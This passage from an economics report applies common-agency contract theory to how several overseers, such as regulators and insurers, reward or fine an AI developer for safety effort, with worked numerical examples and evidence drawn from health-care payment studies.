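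Overseers can also charge too much in total. If two regulators each fined the developer for the whole harm of 1, rather than for their own halves, the developer would pay for the same harm twice and raise its effort to the maximum of 1. The excess effort wastes little in this example, because 0.90 is already close to the maximum, but the waste could be larger with a steeper cost curve.

### When the developer cannot pay

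The efficient result is possible only if the developer can afford the charge, which is very large for rare disasters. In the earlier illustration, care cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly risk of an incident from 2 in 400 to 1 in 400, so the developer needed to receive $400 million more after a safe year than after a bad one. With rewards alone, the overseers pay nearly $400 million in almost every year. If the overseers can charge without limit, they can pay just $2 million after a safe year and collect $398 million after a bad one. Their average cost is then $1 million a year, the same as the cost of care.

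A developer with $100 million in assets can't pay a $398 million charge. The overseers can charge it at most $100 million and must make up the rest with a $300 million bonus, which brings the average cost back to about $299 million. Bankruptcy therefore limits charges most for rare disasters, which are also the risks for which rewards are most expensive.

This limit causes a loss even when there is only one overseer. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) study a single principal who may pay a risk-neutral agent but never charge him. They assume that better results point to more effort and that more effort always increases their combined surplus. In the worst case, the ratio of the efficient surplus to the actual surplus equals the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. If he can only shirk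 or work, the ratio is at most 2. In the running example, it is 1.33 for a joint reward (0.45 against 0.3375). A developer has far more than two levels of effort, which raises the ceiling on the loss but doesn't show that the loss is large.

How much an intermediate limit matters depends on whether the developer must agree to the charge. The table gives effort in the running example under different limits on what the developer can lose after an unsafe outcome. In the two middle columns, the charge is part of a deal that the developer accepts only if it doesn't expect to lose from it. In the last column, the law sets a fine equal to the limit, the treasury keeps the fine, and two equal overseers add whatever rewards they like.

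| Most the developer can lose | Joint deal | Two separate deals | Fine set by law, plus two separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.315 |
| 0.1125 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.334 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.435 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A small negotiated charge does nothing for safety. The overseers use it to recover the developer's rent and cut their bonuses by the same amount. Once the rent is gone, the developer will accept a larger charge only if a larger bonus comes with it, and both give it more reason to take care. Free-riding disappears at this point too, because an overseer that trimmed its bonus would lose the deal altogether. In this example, separate overseers match joint ones once the developer can lose 0.1125, a quarter of what the efficient level requires. (This assumes that the two overseers share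 the charge equally and behave alike. Other equilibria can give somewhat less effort.)

Even a small legal fine raises the developer's safety effort, but effort rises slowly at first. The fine acts like the developer's own interest in safety, so the two overseers cut their rewards by two-thirds of the fine. They stop paying when it reaches 0.5, and beyond that point effort rises by the full 0.9 of any increase in the fine. A developer that can cause more harm than it is worth can't pay for all of it, so the fine may never reach 0.5. For example, a developer worth 0.20 that can cause harm of 1 chooses effort of 0.36 with the overseers' rewards and only 0.18 without them, however large a fine the law allows.

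### Free-riding over risk

The efficient deal also leaves the developer with all the risk. Even at an effort of 0.90, the developer loses 0.45 one time in ten. A developer that dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it, which is why free-riding returned in the earlier version without a ban on charges.

The formula given there follows from this model, which makes the cost of effort explicit. Performance is again the developer's effort, e, plus random noise with variance σ². Effort costs the developer ce²/2, so a larger c makes safety more expensive. The parameter r measures the developer's dislike of risk. Bearing a variance of v in its income is as bad for the developer as losing rv/2 for certain. Overseer i gains bᵢ from each unit of performance, pays the developer βᵢ for it, and can add or subtract a fixed sum. The gains bᵢ sum to B, and the payments βᵢ sum to β, the total incentive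 strength.

Apart from fixed sums, the developer values its income at βe − ce²/2 − rσ²β²/2. The last term doesn't depend on effort, so the developer chooses e = β/c.

Overseers acting together use the fixed sum to take what the developer gains, and so they maximise the total:

Be − ce²/2 − rσ²β²/2

Raising β slightly increases effort at the rate 1/c. Each extra unit of effort is worth B and costs β at the margin, so the gain is (B − β)/c. The developer's compensation for risk rises at the rate rσ²β. Setting the two equal gives:

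β = B/(1 + rcσ²)

An overseer acting alone maximises the combined gain of itself and the developer. More effort is worth bᵢ to the overseer and brings in β − βᵢ from the other overseers, and the developer's marginal cost is again β. The gain is therefore (bᵢ − βᵢ)/c, but the compensation for risk still rises by the full rσ²β, and this overseer has to pay all of it. It stops where bᵢ − βᵢ = rcσ²β. Adding this up over n overseers gives B − β = n·rcσ²β, or:

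β = B/(1 + n·rcσ²)

The structure is the same as when overseers can only reward the developer, except that a risk premium replaces the marginal rent. Each overseer holds back the full premium, so n overseers together hold it back n times.

If rcσ² is 0.05, a joint reward has 95 percent of full strength. Two overseers acting separately provide 91 percent, five provide 80 percent and ten provide 67 percent. All these figures approach 100 percent as rcσ² approaches zero, which is consistent with the risk-neutral result. A large company whose shareholders hold many other investments probably dislikes risk less than a start-up with one product. But when serious incidents are rare, results are a very noisy sign of effort, so even a mild dislike of risk could matter.

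The finding that separate principals free-ride when the agent dislikes risk goes back to Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency*. The simple formula depends on payments that rise in a straight line with performance. Marku (2019), in *Robustness and Games with Linear Best Replies*, notes that earlier work, including a 1996 book by the economist Avinash Dixit, assumed such payments to keep the problem tractable.

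The formula also assumes that the developer must accept all the offers or none. In the earlier example, two principals gain 1 and 5 from a unit of performance, and rcσ² is 0.5. The agent could refuse either offer there, and only the larger principal contracted with him, at a strength of 2. If he must take both contracts or neither, the formula gives a total strength of 3. The smaller principal's share is −0.5, meaning that it pays the agent a fixed sum and takes back 0.5 for each unit of performance. The right to refuse one contract therefore lowers effort in this example. A joint contract would have a strength of 4.

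### Limits on the total or on each payment

Overseers may also have only a partial power to charge the developer. For example, an overseer may be allowed to take money out of what the others pay, as long as the developer's total payment doesn't fall below zero. We call this the sum rule, and the stricter requirement that no single payment fall below zero the separate rule.

For the overseers with stakes of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the table adds what each of them gains under the two rules.

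| Stake | Payment, separate rule | Net gain, separate rule | Payment, sum rule | Net gain, sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.30 | 0.056 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.027 | −0.15 | 0.056 |
| Effort | 0.27 | | 0.225 | |

Under the sum rule, the smallest overseer doubles its gain, while everyone else loses, including the developer. An unrestricted power to charge makes the developer safer, but the limited power under the sum rule makes it less safe, because the overseer takes the money after a different outcome. A charge after an unsafe outcome gives the developer more reason to take care. Under the sum rule, nobody pays the developer after an unsafe outcome, so the overseer can only take from the reward for a safe one, which gives the developer less reason to take care.

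*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* extends the sum-rule result to many cost curves. It proves that an equilibrium in straight-line payments, whose existence it leaves open in general, does exist when costs are proportional to a power k of effort. In the notation used here, with constant stakes, the equilibrium satisfies:

ψ′(e) = S/(n(k − 1) + 1) and tᵢ = Sᵢ − (k − 1)ψ′(e)

The running example has k = 2, which recovers the 1/(n + 1) formula and the payment of −0.15. According to the same result, the overseers jointly act like a single decision-maker who believes effort costs n(k − 1) + 1 times its true cost.

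The formula also gives the shortfall for other cost curves. When k is 1.5, the marginal cost of safety rises slowly, and five equal overseers get only about 18 percent of the effort that a joint reward would produce. When k is 4, they get 63 percent. These percentages are the same under the separate rule because equal overseers all make positive payments.

### Overseers who plan for the worst

In the running example, the separate rule is better than the sum rule but never better than a joint reward. *Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2022) describes a situation in which the separate rule is better than both.

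The model has two principals, each with its own project, and one agent who manages both. The principals see what each project produces but know only some of the actions the agent could take, so each judges a contract by the lowest payoff it could bring, whatever else the agent might be able to do. This reasonably describes an overseer that doesn't know how an AI developer might cut corners.

A principal in this position protects itself by making its own payoff a linear function of the agent's pay, so that anything unexpected the agent does to earn more also earns the principal more. When both principals do this, everyone's payoff depends on the total output of the two projects. Principal i keeps a share θᵢ of the total, and the agent gets the remaining 1 − θ₁ − θ₂. A larger share for the agent never makes the outcome less efficient.

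Under the sum rule, principals who act separately leave the agent a smaller share than they would if they acted together. This is ordinary free-riding, because each principal counts what it gains by keeping more but not what the other loses when the agent has less reason to work.

The separate rule reverses the result because keeping a share now has a price. To keep a share of total output, principal 1 has to take some of what project 2 produces. If project 1 produces nothing and project 2 does well, its payment to the agent would be negative, which the rule forbids. It must therefore add a fixed fee that is large enough to cover the worst case:

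w₁ = (1 − θ₁)y₁ + θ₁(ȳ₂ − y₂)

Here w₁ is what principal 1 pays, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs, and ȳ₂ is the most that project 2 could produce. The fee is θ₁ȳ₂, so it grows with the share the principal keeps. Principals who act jointly pay no fee, because a share of total output can never be negative. Separate principals therefore keep less, and the agent gets more. Marku's thesis describes this as each principal buying a share of all the firms, whereas in Bernheim and Whinston's model each principal sells its firm to the agent.

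The following numbers are invented. Each project can produce at most 1. The best action the principals know of produces an average total of 1.6 and costs the agent 0.4.

| | Agent's share of output | Principals' guaranteed gain, combined | Agent's guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint contract | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Separate contracts, sum rule | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Separate contracts, separate rule | 0.77 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

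The separate rule produces the most efficient outcome but leaves the overseers with almost nothing. They would therefore have a strong reason to merge, which would make the outcome less efficient.

Marku and colleagues apply the model to two countries that tax the same multinational. Competition between the countries leads to a lower overall tax rate than a treaty would if each can tax at most the profits the firm makes within its borders, but to a higher rate if they can also tax profits it makes elsewhere.

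The reversal depends on each principal having its own outcome. If all the overseers share a single outcome, such as a year without a serious incident, the fee vanishes. The lowest payment then occurs when both outputs are zero, and since a share of zero is zero, no fee is needed to keep the payment from being negative. Marku and colleagues analyze such a case, in which two principals value the same public good differently. The principals free-ride on each other, and both end up with the same guaranteed payoff even though one values the good more, much as the paying overseers in the running example all have the same net gain.

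Even so, the agent in that case provides the good at the highest quality. Each improvement in quality costs the agent the same amount, so if the first is worth making, they all are. The developer in the running example faces a rising marginal cost, so a weaker reward always means less effort. The 1/(n + 1) result also assumes that overseers know the developer's cost curve and care about their average gain rather than the worst case.

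The reversal is harder to achieve with more principals, because each must cover the highest possible output of all the others. When the projects are equal, Marku and colleagues' condition requires average output above half the maximum for two principals, above 80 percent for five and above 90 percent for ten. Ordinary free-riding is probably the safer assumption for most developers with many overseers.

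### Whether people make the efficient offers

The efficient results all require each overseer's offers to match exactly how much it prefers one outcome to another. Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, tested in a laboratory whether people make such offers. They compared the "truthful" equilibrium of Bernheim and Whinston's menu auctions, which is always efficient, with one they called "natural", in which each principal offers money for at most one alternative.

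Overseers' offers can lead a developer to choose a project that isn't the best one for the group. In an invented example, an insurer values safety project A at 10 and a compromise project C at 7, while a regulator values project B at 9 and C at 7. Neither gets anything from the other's favourite, so C is the best choice for the group, with a total value of 14. But if each offers 9 for its own favourite and nothing for C, neither can gain by switching to C alone, because it would have to offer more than 9 for a project it values at 7. If the developer breaks the tie in favour of A, the group gets 10 instead of 14.

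The experiment in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* used a game in which the natural and truthful equilibria predicted different choices. In 65 percent of matches, the agent chose the alternative that the natural equilibrium predicted, and in less than 5 percent, the one that the truthful equilibrium predicted. Neither equilibrium accounts for the choices in the remaining 30 percent or so.

This is strong evidence against assuming that overseers will coordinate on the efficient outcome when a developer chooses among several visible projects. It is less directly relevant when effort is hidden and the outcome is either safe or unsafe. In that case, overseers would already naturally pay only for the safe outcome, and the efficient deal adds a charge for the unsafe one.

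## Safety programmes that work only above a minimum investment

In most of the models so far, a slightly larger reward leads to slightly more safety, but a developer can't buy some safety measures a little at a time. To keep its most dangerous systems on a secure site, it has to build the whole site, and a monitoring team that works only on weekdays leaves the weekends uncovered. When such a programme needs money from several overseers, they may all pay nothing, even though each would gain if they all paid.

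Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer show in *Sticking Points* (2019) that this can happen when an investment has a fixed cost. They write about American health care, where many insurers pay the same doctors and hospitals, and a new record system costs a great deal before it helps any patient.

### Two stable outcomes

In an invented example, a programme costs the developer 0.3 and raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.2 to 0.8. Two overseers each have a stake of 0.5. Running the programme makes the developer 60 percentage points more likely to earn a reward for a safe outcome, so the reward must be at least 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 to cover the cost. At exactly 0.5 the developer is indifferent, and we assume, as Frandsen and colleagues do, that it runs the programme.

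The table gives one overseer's expected net gain, depending on what the other does.

| This overseer pays | If the other pays 0.25 | If the other pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If both pay 0.25, the developer runs the programme and each overseer nets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Neither gains by withdrawing, because the programme would stop and leave it with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If neither pays, each also nets 0.10, and neither can do better by paying alone. An overseer that pays the full 0.50 gives up its entire stake and nets nothing. One that offers only 0.25 doesn't get the programme but still has to pay if the outcome happens to be safe, so it nets 0.05.

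Both outcomes are therefore stable, although everyone prefers the first, including the developer, which expects to earn 0.10 after costs instead of nothing. Frandsen and colleagues call the bad outcome a sticking point. An overseer that expects the others to pay nothing is right to pay nothing too, so the overseers can stay there indefinitely.

The more overseers there are, the less pessimistic each has to be about the others to withhold its share. In the example, an overseer should offer its equal share if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that all the others will offer theirs. With two overseers, the other one needs to be only one-third likely to do so. If the overseers decide independently, each of the others has to be about 76 percent likely to offer its share when there are five overseers, and about 89 percent likely when there are ten.

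An overseer would pay at most three-quarters of its stake, or 0.375 here, to secure the programme, because above that it would be better off without it. In general, if the programme costs F and raises the chance of safety from p₀ to p₁, the developer needs a reward of F/(p₁ − p₀), and overseer i will contribute at most Sᵢ(p₁ − p₀)/p₁. The overseers can fund the programme if these maximum contributions add up to at least the reward. They can still end up without the programme if no single maximum contribution covers the whole reward.

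In the example, an overseer can cover the reward by itself only if it holds at least two-thirds of the total stake. With stakes of 0.7 and 0.3, the larger overseer would pay the whole 0.50 if it had to, because it would net 0.16 instead of 0.14, and the sticking point disappears. Splitting a stake among more overseers can therefore create a sticking point. But the split doesn't affect whether they could fund the programme together, because three-quarters of the total stake is the same however they divide it.

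### Fixed costs and gradual effort together

The model in *Sticking Points* is close to Lefebvre and Martimort's apart from the shape of the costs, although in the 2017 working paper all the payers have equal stakes.

Frandsen and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium if the cost of effort rises smoothly and at a rate that never slows. Two equilibria require a kink or a jump in the cost curve, and the payers can get stuck at zero only if it occurs at zero effort, as it does with a fixed cost. When safety can be increased gradually, an overseer responds to larger payments from the others by cutting its own. With a fixed cost, it may instead start paying, because the others' larger payments can make its own contribution enough to get the programme started.

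Most real programmes probably combine a fixed cost with effort that can vary, as in the paper's example of a health record system. The running example can include this if the developer must pay a fixed cost F before doing any safety work, and then pays e²/1.8 as before. The total stake is 1, and there is no safety by luck. A reward of T leaves the developer with 0.45T² before subtracting the fixed cost, so it starts safety work only if T is at least √(F/0.45).

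| Fixed cost | Effort, joint reward | Effort, two equal overseers | Effort, five equal overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 or 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 or 0 | 0.60 or 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 or 0 | 0.85 or 0 |

A fixed cost can reduce free-riding among separate overseers, provided they pay at all. With a fixed cost of 0.20, the developer needs a total reward of 0.667 before it will start, so an overseer that cut its share would lose the whole programme. This removes free-riding at the margin, and two or five overseers who pay get as much effort as a joint reward would produce. With a fixed cost of 0.08, five overseers may not pay at all. If they do, they offer only the minimum that gets the developer started, which is less than they would choose jointly.

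Frandsen and colleagues prove that separate payers never get more effort than a single payer would choose, and that a single payer leaves investment at zero only when zero is efficient. The second result depends on their assumption that success is impossible without investment. In the earlier example, the outcome is safe 20 percent of the time even without the programme. The programme would be worth 0.36 to a single overseer with a stake of 0.6 and would cost only 0.30. The overseer would still decline to pay the reward of 0.50 for a safe outcome, because it would also have to pay when the outcome would have been safe anyway.

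The fixed cost can be a loss of independence rather than money. In an extension of the model, two doctors in different specialties prefer different record systems, and patients benefit most if both use the same one. Forming a joint practice solves the problem, but one doctor gives up some independence. The payers' bonuses have to compensate for that as well, which raises the minimum reward and makes a sticking point more likely. A safety programme that takes decisions away from a developer's product teams might raise the minimum reward in the same way.

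### Getting past the threshold

An outside reward improves safety when free-riding is gradual, but a small one may have no effect at a sticking point. Suppose in the two-overseer example that a government offers the developer 0.10 for a safe outcome. A single overseer would still have to pay 0.40 to get the programme, above its limit of 0.375, so it remains stable for both overseers to pay nothing. If the government offers slightly more than 0.125, one overseer is willing to pay the rest even if the other pays nothing, and the sticking point disappears. The government then pays about 0.10 on average, and the total surplus rises by 0.30.

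If the overseers were already paying, the same offer would make the developer no safer, because they would cut their combined payments from 0.50 to 0.375. Frandsen and colleagues prove a version of each result. With smooth costs, a public reward partly crowds out private ones. At a sticking point, it can lead private payers to start paying, and the return on public money can be arbitrarily high if they were already close to doing so. The second result describes the most favourable case, so it is weak evidence about the return on a typical intervention.

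A subsidy towards the fixed cost can be cheaper than a reward. If the government pays 0.075 of the programme's 0.30 cost, the developer needs a reward of only 0.375, which one overseer is just willing to provide. The subsidy costs less than the outside reward, which costs 0.10 on average because it is also paid when a good outcome is due to luck. The subsidy works only if someone can check that the developer spent the money on the programme, for example on a building or staff.

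Ma and McGuire (1993) study a similar policy for hospitals, where spending on joint costs benefits the patients of every payer. In their model, payers free-ride on one another and hospitals spend too little. A public payer that reimburses joint costs directly, through what they call a pass-through payment, may reduce the shortfall even if it acts only in its own interest, and under some conditions the result is efficient. Medicare, the American public insurer mainly for people over 65, was phasing out such payments when they wrote.

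An overseer could also solve the problem without a government by publicly committing first. In the two-overseer example, if one irrevocably offers 0.13, the other does best to add 0.37, and the programme goes ahead. The first then nets about 0.30 and the second about 0.10, so moving first is profitable if the second sees and believes the offer. The problem remains when offers are secret, simultaneous or easy to withdraw.

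With gradual effort, a first mover makes things worse. In the running example without a fixed cost, an overseer that could commit first would choose to pay nothing and leave the other to pay 0.25. Effort would fall from 0.30 to 0.225. Ma and McGuire likewise attribute part of the hospitals' shortfall to the public payer's advantage in moving first. So it matters whether the developer's next safety improvement is a lump or a small addition before anyone encourages one overseer to take the lead. (An outsider's promise to match payments can help in both cases.)

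### Insurers that share a hospital

In health care, "fee-for-service" means an insurer pays for each treatment separately, so a provider that avoids unnecessary treatment loses income. Frandsen and colleagues interpret such a contract as a bonus of zero. They argue that sticking points can explain why fee-for-service is so common outside Medicare, why doctors coordinate care badly, and why so many of them work in small, single-specialty practices. All of this was well known before they built the model, so explaining it does not test the model.

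The public reward in their model represents Medicare's Accountable Care Organizations (ACOs). These are groups of hospitals or other providers that look after at least 5,000 Medicare patients and keep part of any savings if they meet quality standards. More than 300 existed when the working paper appeared in 2017. One aim of the ACOs was to encourage private insurers to offer similar contracts, and the model implies that their success in this depends on whether the insurers were stuck or free-riding.

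An earlier model by Glazer and McGuire (2002) is less encouraging about what a public payer can achieve. In the model, Medicare pays a set price to any willing provider, while a private payer chooses its providers and pays them according to quality. Some of a provider's quality is common to all its patients, so the provider compromises between the two sets of incentives. The private payer therefore dilutes the effect of Medicare's incentives, though it may also correct some of Medicare's mistakes. If Medicare takes the private payer's response into account, it can free-ride and set its price too low. The model contains no fixed-cost trap, and its predictions still needed testing. But it shows that a large public payer won't necessarily take the lead. Medicare, the largest buyer of hospital care, accounted for only 40 percent of the payments.

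Frandsen and colleagues describe the evidence for their predictions as indirect. They cite a 2006 study led by Meredith Rosenthal, in which health plans with a larger market share were more likely to pay for performance, as we would expect if a larger stake makes it worthwhile to pay alone. They also point to the rapid spread of electronic health records between 2011 and 2013, when ACOs began, but concede that any effect of ACOs is hard to separate from the effect of direct federal subsidies for the same systems. In another study they cite, practices without electronic records most often gave start-up costs as the reason. This supports the assumption of a fixed cost but doesn't show that the cost kept several payers from supporting the investment.

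*Why Don't Commercial Health Plans Use Prospective Payment?* (Baker, Bundorf and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing whether other payers follow when one leads. Since 1984, Medicare has paid hospitals mostly a lump sum for each patient, based on the diagnosis, so a hospital that treats the patient more cheaply keeps the difference. The researchers measured how closely three large insurers' payments to 1,288 hospitals followed the same principle from 2008 to 2012. Their index, the share of the variation in payments explained by patients' diagnosis groups, averaged 0.78 for the commercial insurers and 0.96 for Medicare in 2012.

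They then compared each hospital with itself over time. When the share of a hospital's patients under Medicare's system rose by 10 percentage points, the commercial index rose by about 1 point. As a check, they repeated the analysis with Medicare's own payments, which local conditions shouldn't affect, and found almost no relationship. The increase in the commercial index fits the prediction for payers at a sticking point and contradicts simple crowding out. But it is small compared with the 18-point gap between the two indices, and the researchers acknowledge that another change over time could have caused it. They also inferred the contract terms from claims because they didn't see the contracts.

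Baker and colleagues offer a different explanation for fee-for-service, that hospitals with little competition can insist on it. Moving a hospital from a fairly concentrated market to a fairly competitive one would raise the index by 1.2 points, about as much as the change in Medicare's share. They also cite interviews in which insurers said they preferred to pay by diagnosis, although they did so in only about a third of cases. Insurers would say this whether they were waiting for one another or their hospitals had refused.

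A direct test of common agency would compare how hard a provider works when an incentive scheme covers a small share of its patients with how hard it works when the scheme covers a large share. The study by Baker and colleagues has the variation in patient shares that this test needs, but it measures how other insurers pay rather than the provider's effort or the patients' health.

There is much stronger evidence that one payer's incentive benefits the others. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects on patients*, studied a reform in which Medicare paid a single amount for a bundle of services in randomly chosen areas. The reform applied only to patients in traditional Medicare, but the same providers also treated patients whose Medicare cover came from private insurers. HCCI, a research institute that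 holds insurers' claims data, summarises the effects on the two groups as similar in size. The trial tests an assumption behind both kinds of failure, that a provider's response to one payer also changes what the others get. It doesn't test whether the private insurers paid less as a result, or whether they would otherwise have been stuck.

Bonuses from individual health plans have achieved little. Rosenthal, Frank and Li (2005) examined a plan that paid physician groups for reaching fixed quality targets. In the first year it paid out $3.4 million, 27 percent of what it had set aside. The largest share went to groups that had already met the targets, and these groups improved the least. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, compared changes in medical groups after a large bonus scheme began with changes in a control group, and found no major improvement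 in quality. These studies test whether bonuses work but do not establish why the response was weak. The bonuses may have been too small to cover a fixed cost, but poorly chosen targets could also explain the result.

Some claims about free-riding insurers have even less evidence behind them. A review of health insurance systems, *“Managed competition” for Ireland?*, suggests that free-riding has deterred insurers from investing in preventing bloodstream infections, which a five-item checklist can do. The review offers this as an illustration and doesn't test it. A short checklist also seems unlikely to need a large minimum investment, unless getting hospital staff to use it is expensive.

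Coordination between payers isn't always enough, either. In a Californian pilot, health plans, hospitals and doctors worked together to introduce a single bundled payment for orthopaedic operations. The two participating hospitals treated 35 eligible patients in three years, according to an interview with the evaluators, *Bundled Payment Orthopedic Pilot Program A Bust In California*. Surgery centres treated another 111. RAND's *Effort to Adopt Bundled Payments Across California Falls Short of Goals* (2014) reports that most participants thought the definitions too narrow to cover enough operations, and recommends that future projects ensure sufficient volume. The payers were already talking to one another, so mutual pessimism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This is a single case without a comparison group, but it looks more like the combined stake was too small to cover the cost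 of setting up the programme.

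## Overseers who reward different things

Overseers often want different things, though this report has so far assumed that they all want the same result and that a payment from one therefore serves them all. An insurer may reward a year without a customer data leak while a regulator rewards good results on tests for dangerous chemistry, and the same engineers may work on both. Each reward then affects how much the other overseer gets for its money, and separate rewards can even be higher than a joint one.

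### Two tasks for the same engineers

Let a be the developer's effort on the insurer's task and b its effort on the regulator's. As before, effort equals the probability of a good result. Together the two cost the developer:

½(a² + b²) + γab

γ lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, because the tasks compete for the same people's time. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when a good logging system helps to catch both leaks and misuse. Each overseer has a stake of S in its own task and none in the other. The insurer pays t₁ for a good result on its task, the regulator pays t₂ for a good result on its own, and neither can charge the developer.

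The developer works on each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns, so t₁ = a + γb and t₂ = b + γa. Solving for a gives:

a = (t₁ − γt₂)/(1 − γ²)

The insurer chooses t₁ to maximise a(S − t₁), taking t₂ as given. A slightly higher t₁ raises a at the rate 1/(1 − γ²), but the insurer pays the increase in every good outcome, which is a fraction a of the total. It stops where S − t₁ = t₁ − γt₂, so it pays half of S + γt₂. The regulator reasons in the same way, and both end up paying:

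t = S/(2 − γ)

If the overseers set the rewards together, effort on each task is t/(1 + γ) and their combined gain is 2t(S − t)/(1 + γ). The gain is highest at t = S/2 for any γ. At the full-information level, effort is S/(1 + γ). The table uses an invented stake of 0.4.

| γ | Separate reward | Joint reward | Effort per task, separate | Effort per task, joint | Effort per task, full information |
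|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.20 | 0.178 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Separate overseers pay more than joint ones when the tasks compete and less when the tasks help each other. With competing tasks, the insurer's reward draws engineers away from the regulator's task. The insurer ignores that loss, and the regulator responds by raising its own reward. When γ is 0.5, this bidding produces a total surplus of 0.095, compared with 0.080 under a joint reward and 0.107 with full information. The overseers would still rather merge, because together they net 0.053 under a joint reward and only 0.047 separately, but merging would cut safety effort by a quarter.

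When γ is −0.5, the overseers free-ride again, since each gets some benefit from the other's reward. The free-riding is milder than when two equal overseers reward a single task, and they get 80 percent of the joint level instead of two-thirds.

Bidding can also draw effort to a task that isn't worth doing. If γ is 0.5 and the regulator's stake is only 0.2, the engineers' time is worth more on the insurer's task, so b, the effort on the regulator's task, would be zero under either a joint reward or full information. When the overseers set rewards separately, the engineers put effort of 0.21 into the insurer's task and 0.05 into the regulator's.

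The sign of γ is hard to determine for a real developer and probably depends on the time horizon. Within a single month, the developer has a fixed number of engineers, so almost any two tasks compete for their time. Over several years, it can hire more people and build tools that serve both tasks.

### Work that nobody measures

Some useful safety work has no result that an overseer can reward. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that this can be a reason to keep rewards weak even for work that is easy to measure. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

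The two-task example can show the same thing. Suppose nobody can measure b, but the developer cares about it a little, as if a good result were worth 0.2. With γ at 0.5 and no rewards, it chooses b = 0.20 and does nothing on the measured task. An insurer with a stake of 0.4 in the measured task would pay 0.25 for it, which raises effort on that task to 0.20 and lowers effort on the unmeasured one to 0.10. An overseer that also valued the unmeasured task at 0.4 would pay only 0.15, which leaves b at 0.17. The insurer has no reason to pay less if somebody else bears the loss from lower effort on the unmeasured task.

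If work on each task helps with the other, the insurer unintentionally raises effort on the unmeasured task by rewarding the measured one. With γ at −0.5, a reward of 0.25 raises that effort from 0.27 to 0.43.

Overseers can weaken the incentive for safety effort further when they see the results on each other's tasks and write them into their own contracts. In the version where the developer dislikes risk, must accept both contracts or neither, and receives payments that rise linearly with performance, suppose each overseer gains 0.4 from a unit of performance on its own task, and γ and rσ² are both 0.5. The insurer then pays 0.28 for each unit on its own task and deducts 0.12 for each unit on the regulator's. The deduction draws engineers back to the insurer's task and relieves the developer of some risk, for which the insurer can charge a fee. The regulator does the same with the tasks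 swapped, so the developer receives a net 0.16 per unit on either task, compared with 0.23 under a joint contract.

A rule that let each overseer reward only its own task would raise the payment to 0.29. Dixit recommended this kind of restriction in his 1996 book, where he used a model of several principals and tasks to explain why government agencies so often have weak incentives. Without such a rule, if the developer dislikes risk, separate contracts fall short even when the tasks are unrelated. Mastrolia and Ren, who give each principal a separate project, likewise find that separate and combined offers produce the same effort only in the first-best case.

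The economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné suggests another remedy in *Incentives in Common Agency*, based on contingent monitoring, in which the result on one task decides whether an overseer checks another. In a simple version, which is not his, the regulator examines b only when a has gone well, and pays a bonus w if b has gone well too. The developer expects to collect wab, which offsets the γab in its costs. A bonus of 0.5 would cancel a γ of 0.5, and with a larger one the developer would gain most by doing the two competing tasks together.

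Sinclair-Desgagné argues that his scheme can also align principals who disagree about the tasks without merging them, and that some of them need to control only the tasks they set. The scheme works if the agent's dislike of risk falls fast enough as he gets richer. Nobody knows whether an AI company meets that condition, but the idea of scrutinizing a developer with excellent scores most closely doesn't depend on it.

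### Overseers who want opposite results

Overseers sometimes want opposite results. A regulator may want the developer to hold back a product until it passes a demanding test, while a large customer wants it on the agreed date. Lefebvre and Martimort analyse such a conflict between a group that favours a reform and one that opposes it.

Let e now be the probability that the developer holds the product back. The regulator pays t₁ if it does, and the customer pays t₂ if it doesn't, so the developer chooses the effort at which ψ′(e) = t₁ − t₂. As before, the regulator reduces its payment by the marginal rent eψ″(e). The customer reduces its payment by (1 − e)ψ″(e), because it pays with probability 1 − e, and it pays nothing if its stake is smaller than this reduction.

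In the running example, a regulator with a stake of 1 and no opposition gets effort of 0.45. The customer would then have to give up 0.55/0.9, or about 0.61, before its payment had any effect. The table shows the results for different customer stakes.

| Customer's stake in prompt release | Separate offers | Joint offer | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
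| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A customer with an opposing stake of 0.5 stays out, so the developer behaves as if the customer didn't exist. Effort in that row is still exactly right, because the regulator's underpayment offsets the customer's lack of opposition. With a larger opposing stake, the developer puts in too much effort. So even when nobody opposes the effort, someone may be losing from it.

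The developer benefits when its overseers disagree. When the customer's stake is 0.8, the developer expects to gain 0.21 after costs, nearly twice the 0.11 it would make from the regulator alone. Lefebvre and Martimort prove that two opposed groups can always gain by merging, partly because they stop bidding against each other. Here, merging the overseers raises the combined payoff of the overseers and the developer when the customer's stake is 0.8, but lowers it when the stake is 0.2, because the overseers together gain 0.009 while the developer loses 0.041.

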